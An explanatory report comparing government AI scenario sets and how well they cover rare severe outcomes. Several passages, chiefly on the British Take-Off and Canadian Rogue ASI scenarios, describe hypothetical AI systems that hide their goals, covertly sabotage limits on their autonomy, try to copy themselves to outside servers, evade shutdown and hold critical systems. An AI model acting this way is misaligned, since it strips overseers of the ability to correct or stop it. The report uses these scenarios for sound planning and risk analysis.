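# Scenario sets for advanced AI in government planning and how they cover rare severe outcomes

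## What a scenario set is and why governments use one

A government that plans for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to commit money and staff and pass laws years before anyone knows how capable the technology will be. For example, if a ministry of education redesigns vocational training this year, the first students in the new program will finish around 2030. They will compete with software much like today's if AI progress has stalled by then, but many of the jobs they trained for may be gone if it has sped up. The ministry cannot wait to find out which will happen, and the experts it might ask disagree.

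Views differ widely on how fast AI will progress. The specialists consulted for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress to 2030. The paper treats outcomes from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human abilities as plausible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. The report calls contingency planning across several scenarios essential when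 evidence is this thin.

A ministry that plans for its experts' single best guess may prepare for an outcome that none of them expects. If half expect AI progress to plateau and half expect it to take off, for example, their average forecast is moderate progress. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a study of how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) treats uncertainty, argues that basing policy on one agreed prediction also gives advisers reason to play down their doubts and sound more certain than the evidence allows.

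The alternative is a scenario set, a small group of contrasting scenarios that planners use together. The ministry asks how its training programme would fare in each scenario, rather than which future will come.

### The basic terms

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold. Planners write scenarios to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. The IPCC's definition requires "a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions about key driving forces". For example, a scenario in which AI does nearly all office work in 2030 but office employment has not changed would not qualify unless the writer could explain how both could be true.

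A critical uncertainty is a factor that greatly affects the outcome and whose future value nobody knows, such as the speed of AI progress. The number of 18-year-olds in 2030 matters to the ministry, but it doesn't qualify because demographers already know it fairly well. The name of the leading AI company in 2030 is unknown, but it may not qualify either, because it may make no difference to a training programme.

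Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The IPCC's definition also includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the results. Even when a probability range is available, it can be too wide to guide a decision. The IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities between 0 and 5%, so a flood manager who would act differently at 1% than at 5% cannot choose between those actions from that term alone.

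The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the current British set, goes further and says that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI, since by 2029 everyone will know whether progress slowed in 2028. A department can postpone part of its decision if the evidence will arrive in time. Otherwise, it needs a plan that works whatever the answer turns out to be.

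A rare severe outcome is one that would cause very large harm and whose likelihood is either judged low or unknown. Climate scientists call such outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact", and the IPCC applies the phrase to outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". A low probability is different from an unknown one. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which is seldom, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to count. Being unable to put a number on an outcome's probability does not justify calling it improbable.

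Coverage is how well the scenarios in a set represent the futures that would change a decision, including the severe ones. It depends on who is making the decision, so five scenarios that differ mainly in unemployment may serve a labour ministry well but be nearly useless to a defence ministry.

### Forecasts, projections, war games and risk registers

Officials have other tools for thinking about the future, and people often call all of them scenarios. One example, the work that society may have handed to AI agents by 2030, shows how these tools differ. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

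A forecast states how likely a defined event is. For example, a forecast might give a 40% chance (an invented figure) that an AI agent will complete a month-long software project alone by the end of 2030. In January 2031, somebody could check whether that had happened.

A projection extends a trend. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task that AI systems can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. The Government Office for Science puts that length at 12 hours in February 2026, for tasks that systems complete about half the time. If the doubling continued at the same rate, the length would reach about 3,700 hours, or two years of one person's work, by December 2030. If it doubled every four months instead, the length would reach well over a century of one person's work. The arithmetic doesn't show that the trend will continue, and success on software tasks does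 not imply equal autonomy on other tasks.

A scenario describes a possible situation and how it came about. In Take-Off, the fastest-moving of the British scenarios, automated AI research leads to rapid improvement in AI, an arms race pushes safety aside, and firms hand entire projects to AI agents. People keep the right to sign off on big decisions, but they nearly always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. An official can use the scenario to ask whether her department's plan would still work in that world and who would notice if it didn't, but it gives no percentage that could be scored for accuracy.

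A war game adds players who make decisions. For example, some officials play ministers, others play an AI company or a rival state, and a referee announces that an AI agent in the national payments network has copied itself to a server abroad. What happens next depends on whether the players shut the network down, so two games with the same opening can end quite differently. A written scenario can provide the opening, but it cannot show how tired people with partial information will decide.

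A risk-register entry is a row in a table that names a risk, such as "loss of control over an AI agent in critical infrastructure", and lists its likelihood score, impact score, owner and countermeasures. Ministers can compare it with the entries for floods and power cuts, and its owner has to act on it, whereas most scenarios don't require anyone to act. But the entry needs a likelihood score, and nobody can justify one under deep uncertainty. It also omits the circumstances in which the event happens. Losing control of an agent would have different consequences if agents handled all payments than if they handled 2% of them.

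### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Foresight practitioners sort futures with a diagram called the futures cone, which starts at the present and widens with time. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, gives the version in common use. Possible futures might happen, perhaps using knowledge that nobody has yet; his example is warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given the current understanding of how the world works. Probable futures are likely, usually because current trends lead there. Each class sits inside the one before it. Preferred futures depend on a person's values and may lie anywhere in the cone.

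Government AI scenario sets are presented as plausible futures. The British and OECD sets deliberately leave out how likely each scenario is, a choice that is still disputed. They also don't present the scenarios as goals. The Government Office for Science leaves new British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test their own policies, and it treats choosing a preferred future and working backwards from it as a separate exercise.

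Requiring scenarios to be "plausible" excludes many futures, but sources define the word differently. Hobbs and colleagues keep a scenario when the evidence is insufficient to discount it. Voros counts a future as plausible only if it could happen on present understanding, which requires something closer to a mechanism. The OECD test admits more futures.

Both tests also depend on who applies them and when. Voros points out that the Moon landing moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. He added the "preposterous" class because some people refused, sometimes vehemently, to consider certain ideas. Take-Off includes an AI system that conceals its goals and controls critical systems. An official who proposed that story for a government publication ten years ago might well have met the same refusal. So some futures never become candidates because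 nobody is willing to raise them.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

The method began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might start and proceed. Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He had no record of such wars to base calculations on. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone has to make a decision.

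Pierre Wack took the idea into business at the oil company Shell. His team's scenarios of the early 1970s prepared managers for a sharp rise in the oil price before the 1973 crisis, and that success made the method famous. Wack cared more about changing what managers could imagine than about being right. The style that grew out of this work uses a handful of stories that differ in how a few key uncertainties turn out.

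Public bodies also adopted small sets of scenarios. The IPCC used four emissions scenarios in its first assessment in 1990. Britain's first AI set followed in 2023, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives its purpose as finding a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. Kahn had concentrated on the worst that could happen, while Shell wanted a range of business conditions. A government preparing for AI needs to cover both, usually in about five scenarios.

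### The price of a short list

Six uncertainties with two possible values each make 64 combinations. A department testing 20 policies against every combination would need 1,280 checks, compared with 100 for a set of five scenarios. Busy people who did not write the scenarios also have to remember them, and they stop reading if there are too many.

But planners who leave out a scenario are assuming that the plan would not have failed in it. For example, a coastal defence plan that fails once the sea has risen 30 centimetres will pass every test if the highest scenario in the set is a rise of 25. Likewise, an emergency plan for AI that relies on operators switching off a faulty system will pass in every scenario where the switch works. The exercise then makes planners more confident in the plan without giving them better reason to be.

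### What "rare and severe" covers for AI

Four kinds of outcome recur in the discussion of advanced AI.

Loss of human control has the most precise definition. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

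Mass-casualty misuse means deliberately using AI to kill on a large scale, most obviously with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds attackers back.

A war driven by an AI race could start without any system malfunctioning. In Take-Off, states fear that even a small lead would let a rival use cyberwarfare to leave them "blind and defenceless", so they act more recklessly. Automated decisions also leave less time to correct mistakes.

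Extreme concentration of power would follow if a government, a company or a small group controlled AI systems that nobody else could match. Take-Off also includes a version of this, in which a partnership between the US government and leading companies directs millions of AI workers and decides when allies and the public get access.

These outcomes make one another more likely, since a race gives developers a reason to neglect the work that keeps systems under control. But not all of them depend on very fast progress. Open Frontier, a British scenario in which progress slows, still includes rogue systems that accumulate resources and evade shutdown. A planner who doubts that AI will advance very quickly by 2030 therefore cannot rule out all of these outcomes.

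*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the assessment on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that expert views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. Some experts do not think these outcomes are rare. If they are right, a scenario set that omits loss of control leaves out part of the range that planners should ordinarily expect.

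## The scenario sets governments have built for advanced AI

Whether a scenario set leaves out loss of control, or any other severe outcome, depends largely on who wrote it and for whom, as two British sets, one from the OECD and two from Canada show. One Canadian group considered a future that could end humanity, while another wrote about AI companions and unfair insurance premiums.

### The British scenarios of June 2026

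The Government Office for Science wrote the current British set with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Officials from 13 departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to the workshops. The office wants the whole government to use the scenarios as a shared baseline, so they include little detail about any one sector. A transport or education team has to work out what each scenario would mean for roads or schools, as the health department has already done for hospitals and care.

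Six uncertainties vary from scenario to scenario:

- Capability is how far AI improves beyond the systems of 2026.
- Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries compete at the front, and whether the public can get the best systems.
- Security is high when AI systems do what people intend and malicious users can do little damage with them.
- Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much freedom they give it.
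- Labour displacement is how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them.
- Global cooperation runs from open rivalry to shared rules.

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
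| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3. Each scale covers only the range the office considers plausible for 2030. So a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

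Slow Burn and Open Frontier describe almost the same technology. In both, progress slows after 2028, and AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition keep AI under tight control, and the office compares its spread to that of electricity in the early 20th century. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download perform almost as well as the best ones. Businesses adopt AI about as fast as they adopted the internet, Chinese systems become the default outside the US and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

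Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of technology, with AI able to finish projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have led allies to agree on safety standards, people still supervise most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies control the leading systems, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

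Officials can compare scenarios with the same technology to see how much the outcome depends on other factors. They can't do this with Take-Off because it is the only scenario with the top score for capability. The set has no scenario with equally fast progress in which the systems behave well or everyone has access to them. It also has none in which AI of roughly average human ability escapes control, since both scenarios at that level score 4 or 5 for security.

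The scenarios leave out new British policy but include actions by other governments. In Take-Off, for example, China has nationalised its AI sector. The office generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it acknowledges that laws, culture or limited access could hold adoption back.

### Take-Off, and where its story ends

In the Take-Off scenario, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. The most advanced American system, which leads the field, accidentally acquired hidden goals during training that make it resist human control. It covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated, each fix appears to work, and its reasoning has become too opaque to check. People dismiss the warnings because of the race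 with China, and the AI keeps control of critical systems.

Most people in this world live with both abundance and insecurity. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels. Close allies such as Britain get limited access to the best AI several months after the US government does, and the public waits several months more.

The narrative for 2030 ends before any catastrophe. The AI system could do enormous harm but hasn't yet. Relations between the great powers are as tense as in the Cold War, but the race has not led to war between them. The office covers the most severe outcomes in a short outlook to 2040, in which AI systems might take extreme measures to keep or increase their power, such as disrupting national infrastructure, using scientific knowledge to cause harm or persuading powerful people. The office writes that, in the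 most extreme case, "this could pose an existential threat", and adds that bad actors who got hold of the systems could also cause critical harm.

Suppose an AI system manages the supply of medicines to British hospitals. Testing this plan against the Take-Off scenario would prompt officials to ask whether they would notice that the system was hiding something and whether they could still replace it. It wouldn't help them work out how hospitals would cope if the system stopped, because in the scenario the system is still running in 2030. The office's guidance on adding sudden shocks to a scenario lets a team add such a failure, but the team has to think of it.

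There is a case for leaving extinction out of the scenarios, since most policies can only make a difference before a catastrophe and few departments could do anything useful with a scenario in which everyone is dead. That doesn't justify leaving out disasters far less severe than extinction, which make up much of the outlook's list. Officials could prepare in detail for a national power cut that lasted a week, for example.

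Other British scenarios also place some of their worst possibilities after 2030. In the outlook for Transformation Economy, AI might take over AI research completely and suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform human experts. Even if those systems remained secure, people would probably lose influence because they would hand more and more decisions to AI. In Augmented Growth, dangerous systems could spread because nobody can enforce safety standards worldwide.

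### What changed from the first British set

The office (GO-Science) wrote its first scenarios quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024 but did not come out until April 2025. It had five uncertainties because the effect on jobs was still counted as part of how people use AI. The team consulted over 70 experts and warned that, because it had worked quickly, it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

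GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign scenario. It had assumed no intervention by the British government, and most of the experts it spoke to thought things would go well only if the government intervened. It also commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants put safety above capability and found the risks of AI easier to imagine than the benefits.

The office added Augmented Growth to the current set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It kept the total at five by dropping Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In the 2023 set, that scenario had the maximum score for capability and access and the minimum for safety.

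Annex C of the current set explains that Unpredictable Advanced AI overlapped with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, so the office merged them into Take-Off. The new scenario keeps the danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals, but it drops the open access. Take-Off scores only 2 for access, and its notable developers have stopped releasing downloadable models. In the current set, the highest access score occurs only with the slowest technical progress. The set has therefore lost the scenario that most closely fitted the risk of an amateur using the best AI in existence to make a biological weapon.

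The office also made the remaining dangers more explicit. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 4 for safety, even though one of its systems may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. "Take-Off" scores 1 for safety. It also scores 1 for global cooperation, down from 2, because the AI race has become a key theme.

The remaining scenarios changed less. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint permanently. The AI "Wild West" became Open Frontier and now represents a slowdown, so its capability score fell from 3 to 1. AI Disrupts the Workforce became Transformation Economy. Its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because job losses on that scale would require a great many firms to use AI.

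One scenario now has the top score for capability, compared with two in 2023, and two have the lowest score, compared with one. The new scale starts from the technology of 2026, so its lowest score describes much better systems than the lowest score did in 2023. The change in scores therefore doesn't show that the office has become more sceptical about AI.

### The OECD's range of capabilities

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios around the single question of how fast the most advanced AI systems will improve by 2030. They wrote for governments in general and received comments from nine national delegations, including those of Brazil and the United Kingdom. Their working paper does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

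The scenarios use nine OECD indicators to describe how capable AI might become, covering abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and handling physical objects. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them.

The paper also estimates the length of task that AI will be able to finish more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimates start from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and adjust the assumed growth rate for each scenario. Each scenario has a historical analogue.

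| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at double the starting length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
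| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The estimate for Progress Stalls was already out of date when the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, the length had reached 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science.

The indicators describe the scenarios more fully than the task lengths do. In Progress Stalls, no score changes. In Progress Slows, AI reaches 4 for language but stays at 2 for physical manipulation, so robots remain mostly confined to places such as warehouses and laboratories. In Progress Continues, AI scores 4 on most cognitive abilities, and people set its goals and limits while it does much of the work alone. In Progress Accelerates, AI reaches human level on seven indicators and 4 on the two that concern robots.

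These four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at the same relative rates as today. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption:

- Progress Stalls has AI as a Narrow Tool (variant A), which gets better at tasks such as coding and mathematics but not much else, and Simple AI Agents (B), which can carry out simple computer tasks on their own.
- Progress Slows has Simple Robots (C), which cope with changing surroundings, and Socially-Limited AI (D), which struggles in live conversation with several people.
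- Progress Continues has Forgetful AI (E), which cannot durably learn anything new after training, and Digital-Only AI (F), which is of little use in the physical world.
- Progress Accelerates has Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI (G), which equals humans on all nine indicators, and Superintelligence (H), which surpasses them on seven and equals them on the other two.

Superintelligence is the most extreme future in the paper, but the paper describes only what the AI could do. It doesn't specify who owns the AI, whether anyone controls it or what its owners want. The same description would fit a world in which AI cures most diseases and one in which it kills everybody. The social background is also unspecified, so rapid progress might come with enthusiastic adoption, for example, or with growing public hostility. A government that wants to prepare for harm has to add these details itself,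 but it can consider very fast progress without assuming, as Take-Off does, that the systems are deceptive.

In interviews, nine experts, mostly computer scientists, described the AI performance they expected by 2030. Their descriptions matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but all of them considered a wide range of scenarios plausible. For some, that range included Progress Accelerates or Superintelligence. Some thought that progress might halt, and some doubted that AI would match humans even within decades.

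A set based only on what these experts expected would have had two scenarios and left out a standstill and human-level AI. The authors kept those two because they also asked what was plausible. However, the interviews are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The authors chose nine people for their technical knowledge and did not report how many held each view, so "some" could mean two people or six.

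### Canada's national security workshop

In March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry met in Ottawa for a day to discuss what the next generations of AI could mean for national security. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and makes recommendations, which do not necessarily reflect every participant's or organisation's views.

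They vary three things: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers compete at the front. Improvement ranges from a stall to exponential progress, in which many human-level systems work in parallel and produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that could be more capable than all of humanity combined. From these variables they derived five scenarios for 2030:

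- In AI Stall, systems are about as capable as today's but easier to control. The economy grows rapidly, and the main danger is misuse.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI is advanced but still below human level. Users can mostly control it, but society as a whole has become vulnerable, and people gradually lose their role in decisions.
- In Hypercompetition, two or more actors have superintelligent systems that they can control. The danger is "hyperwar", a war that AI drives or triggers.
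- In Hyperpower, only one actor has such a system, which could lead to global tyranny.
- In Rogue ASI, nobody can control the superintelligence, and the survival of humanity is at risk.

Take-Off combines three dangers that Hypercompetition, Hyperpower and Rogue ASI present separately. If a policy fails in Take-Off, an official has to find out whether the arms race, the concentration of power or the deceptive system caused the failure. This matters because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, putting all advanced AI under a single authority might end a race but would make tyranny easier.

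The recommendations differ by scenario for the same reason. Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose arms-control agreements against hyperwar, and checks and balances within companies and states against tyranny. They want governments to address rogue superintelligence by preventing anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable.

The five scenarios were chosen to draw attention to "largely neglected" risks, which is why three of them include superintelligence by 2030. This does not mean the paper gives superintelligence a 60% chance. It expresses likelihoods only loosely, calling a stall unlikely at the current pace and suggesting that AGI and ASI could possibly arrive within one or two years. It argues that the stakes, the investment and the views of credible scientists make it imprudent not to prepare.

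A set chosen in this way suits a security service better than a labour ministry, because its variables do not include jobs or adoption. Since the set was meant to expose dangers, strong measures against those dangers will also tend to look better when officials use it to compare policies. Those officials should add some scenarios in which such measures would be costly and unnecessary.

### Policy Horizons Canada's everyday futures

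Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's own foresight organisation, took a very different approach. Its *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026, presents four scenarios to officials who introduce AI or make policy about it. The scenarios differ mainly in which part of life they examine, and they condense 20 insights from an earlier publication. They have no stated end date, but several illustrations show life in 2035.

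In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and AI systems watch people almost everywhere, and many have given up on privacy. In one illustration, a school reports to a mother that her son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates. In "Wired for connection", people let AI agents manage their friendships and love lives. In "Algorithms in the shadows", organisations have rushed to use unreliable AI, and people struggle to get mistakes corrected. An insurer has to settle a lawsuit after using faulty AI and improperly collected data to set premiums. A sign in a nature reserve warns hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear. The fourth scenario is "Automation's ripples and riptides".

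"Algorithms in the shadows" also describes conditions that could lead to something worse. Organisations use unreliable AI in decisions about life-saving care, attackers frequently target the systems that infrastructure depends on, and AI is a powerful weapon for "bad actors". Each of these points gets only a line or two, while the illustrations show rejected tenants and a phone that blocks its owner's friend. The illustrations make these smaller harms easy to picture and remember, but an emergency planner would need to work out the larger dangers herself.

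Policy Horizons Canada knew about more extreme scenarios, since its staff led two of the discussion groups at the Ottawa workshop. It presents its work as a complement to other federal thinking about AI. Together, the two Canadian sets cover subjects ranging from a teenager's friendships to human extinction. However, someone who reads only the everyday set could prepare for biased insurance premiums without ever considering a war over superintelligence.

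### How the sets compare

The scenario sets differ on where the plausible range of AI capability ends. The British office now rules out a stall, since even its Slow Burn scenario has substantially better AI than 2026, whereas the OECD paper and the Ottawa workshop both include one. The British Take-Off scenario has AI that outperforms experts, but the OECD's Superintelligence scenario and three of the workshop's scenarios have even more capable AI. The current British set thus covers the narrowest range of AI capability of the three, although it covers the widest range of what people might do with AI.

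Mass-casualty misuse gets less attention than the other severe outcomes. In the Ottawa scenarios, misuse is the main danger only in AI Stall, which has the least capable AI. The current British set describes it as possible in Open Frontier or Take-Off, but not as having happened by 2030. By contrast, loss of control, war between AI powers and extreme concentration of power each have their own workshop scenario.

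Many of the same people worked on these scenario sets, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sets would be. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is also listed among the outside experts for the current British set. One of the nine experts the OECD interviewed works at the AI Security Institute, which helped write the British scenarios. Cass-Beggs formerly headed strategic foresight at the OECD. The writing team of the International AI Safety Report contributed to the OECD paper, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, was another of the nine experts. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it helps authors correct each other's mistakes. But if this group has overlooked a possible future, it could be missing from several sets.

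| Set | Made by and for | Horizon | What varies | What stays fixed | Likelihoods | Most severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 set | British government, for policymakers and AI experts | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, geopolitics | No new British policy | None | Unpredictable Advanced AI: serious harm from misuse and accidents |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Privy Council Office and a think tank, for security officials | 2030 | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | Jobs and adoption are not separate variables | In words only; a stall is "unlikely" | Rogue ASI: a threat to humanity's survival |
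| Hobbs and colleagues | OECD staff, for governments generally | 2030 | Speed of progress; balance of abilities in the variants | Relative progress of different abilities in the main scenarios | None | Superintelligence, with no harm described |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Canadian government, for officials who introduce AI or make policy on it | Not stated; illustrations show 2035 | The part of life that AI affects | AI is in wide use | None | Algorithms in the shadows: physical harm, attacks on AI-dependent infrastructure |
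| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | British government, for all departments | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Capability, access, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | No new British policy | None | Take-Off: deceptive AI controls critical systems; catastrophe only in the outlook |

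## Reducing many combinations to a few scenarios

The current British set uses six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. These scores can combine in 15,625 ways, and the set includes five of those combinations. Planners choose which combinations to keep by methods ranging from drawing on a whiteboard to running a computer search, and each method tends to leave out different futures.

### The two-axis method

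In the simplest method, planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most, draw them as crossing lines and write one scenario for each of the four quarters. A group of officials can do this in an afternoon without software. The scenarios are easy to remember because each has an obvious opposite.

Suppose a health department builds a two-by-two grid of scenarios from the speed of AI progress and the number of companies that control the best systems. The grid doesn't determine whether those systems are safe, so the writers have to decide that for each scenario. If they make AI dangerous in the scenario with fast progress and many companies, the set will have no scenario with fast progress, many companies and safe AI.

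When scenarios are sorted on two axes, very different outcomes can fall in the same quarter of the grid. *The future of AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts its five scenarios by whether AI improves quickly or gradually, and whether one actor dominates its development or several compete. The Plateau scenario falls in the quarter where progress is gradual and development is spread widely, but it has two endings. In "A bright winter", investors lose interest, cheap local models spread and most people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful downloadable model, and hackers use it to cripple shops, logistics networks and local governments.

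The choice of axes matters too. Six uncertainties offer 15 possible pairs, and a labour ministry that picked capability and job losses would leave out security. If the two uncertainties are closely related, some quarters may seem absurd. For example, people probably use AI more as it becomes more capable, so officials may not take seriously a scenario in which AI is very capable but unused.

### Morphological analysis step by step

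Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. Norwegian security planners have used it, and so have both the British government and the Centre for Future Generations for AI. It has five steps:

1. List the possible values of each uncertainty.
2. Form every combination. If there are *n* uncertainties with *k* values each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations.
3. Test the values in pairs, and delete every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.
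4. Group the remaining combinations that tell similar stories.
5. Choose the few that will become scenarios.

Testing pairs of values saves work when there are many uncertainties. Nine uncertainties with two values each produce 512 combinations but only 144 pairs, and a pair is much easier to judge than a combination of nine values. However, each rejected pair rules out a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512, so one bad judgement can remove many futures.

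Planners reject some pairs because they are contradictory. A company can't be a year ahead of all its competitors and only six months ahead of one of them. Other pairs conflict with a belief about causes. An analyst might rule out unreliable AI that nearly every organisation uses because she thinks nobody would buy it, but Policy Horizons Canada built "Algorithms in the shadows" around organisations that rushed to use it. Planners also drop pairs they consider possible but not useful, which is an editorial decision rather than a judgement about consistency.

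### The British case: 32, 13, 5

For its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five broad ones and defined two extreme outcomes for each in 2030. Capability, for example, could be low, with AI that improves gradually and only responds to requests, or high, with an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science acknowledged that two outcomes were unrealistically few, but it needed a manageable number of combinations and added detail back later.

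Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and eliminated the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The team then used expert votes to select five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Such a vote can also remove a severe scenario that passed the plausibility and coherence tests.

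Rejecting just four pairs can reduce 32 combinations to 13, if the pairs overlap in the right way. In its description of the method, GO-Science doesn't say how many pairs it rejected or which 19 combinations it eliminated.

In the final scores, however, all three scenarios in which a few companies controlled access got 4 or 5 for safety, and both scenarios with open access got 1 or 2. The set had no scenario in which a few companies controlled dangerous AI, and none in which AI was both open and safe. A department that tested a ban on downloadable models against these five scenarios could easily have concluded that closed AI is safe. Either the consistency test or the vote removed those combinations, but outsiders can't tell which.

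The 2026 revision filled half of this gap, since Take-Off combines tightly controlled access with the lowest security score, but there is still no scenario that is both open and safe. The Government Office for Science says its method is unchanged, but a sixth uncertainty with two outcomes would double the number of combinations to 64, and the office doesn't report how many it considered or rejected this time. It traces four of the five scenarios to predecessors from 2023, so the team may never have reconsidered the combinations it rejected that year.

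Separating job losses from adoption made possible a new kind of scenario, Augmented Growth, in which people use AI heavily and mostly keep their jobs. The office also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, from access to capability because they affect capability more directly.

### The Centre for Future Generations: 512, 10, 5

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent as possible. It set aside factors that mainly act through those nine, such as a Chinese move against Taiwan that disrupts the supply of chips, and factors that mostly result from them, such as job losses. The British office had treated job losses as a separate uncertainty.

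Each of the nine factors is either true or false:

| Factor | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole research and development process at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses it this way |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
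| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
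| Escalating US-China rivalry | Both governments have started huge projects to win a decisive strategic advantage through AI |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most advanced AI |

Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre explains four exclusions:

- It excluded escalating rivalry without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority until AI research was producing exponential gains.
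- It excluded worlds with neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research, because less capable AI makes alignment less critical.
- It excluded a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead, unless there is a multilateral agreement, because it assumed that companies would otherwise lead development and that both could not be true.
- It excluded powerful open models without large-scale misuse. The centre considered this combination plausible but thought misuse was more relevant to policy, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

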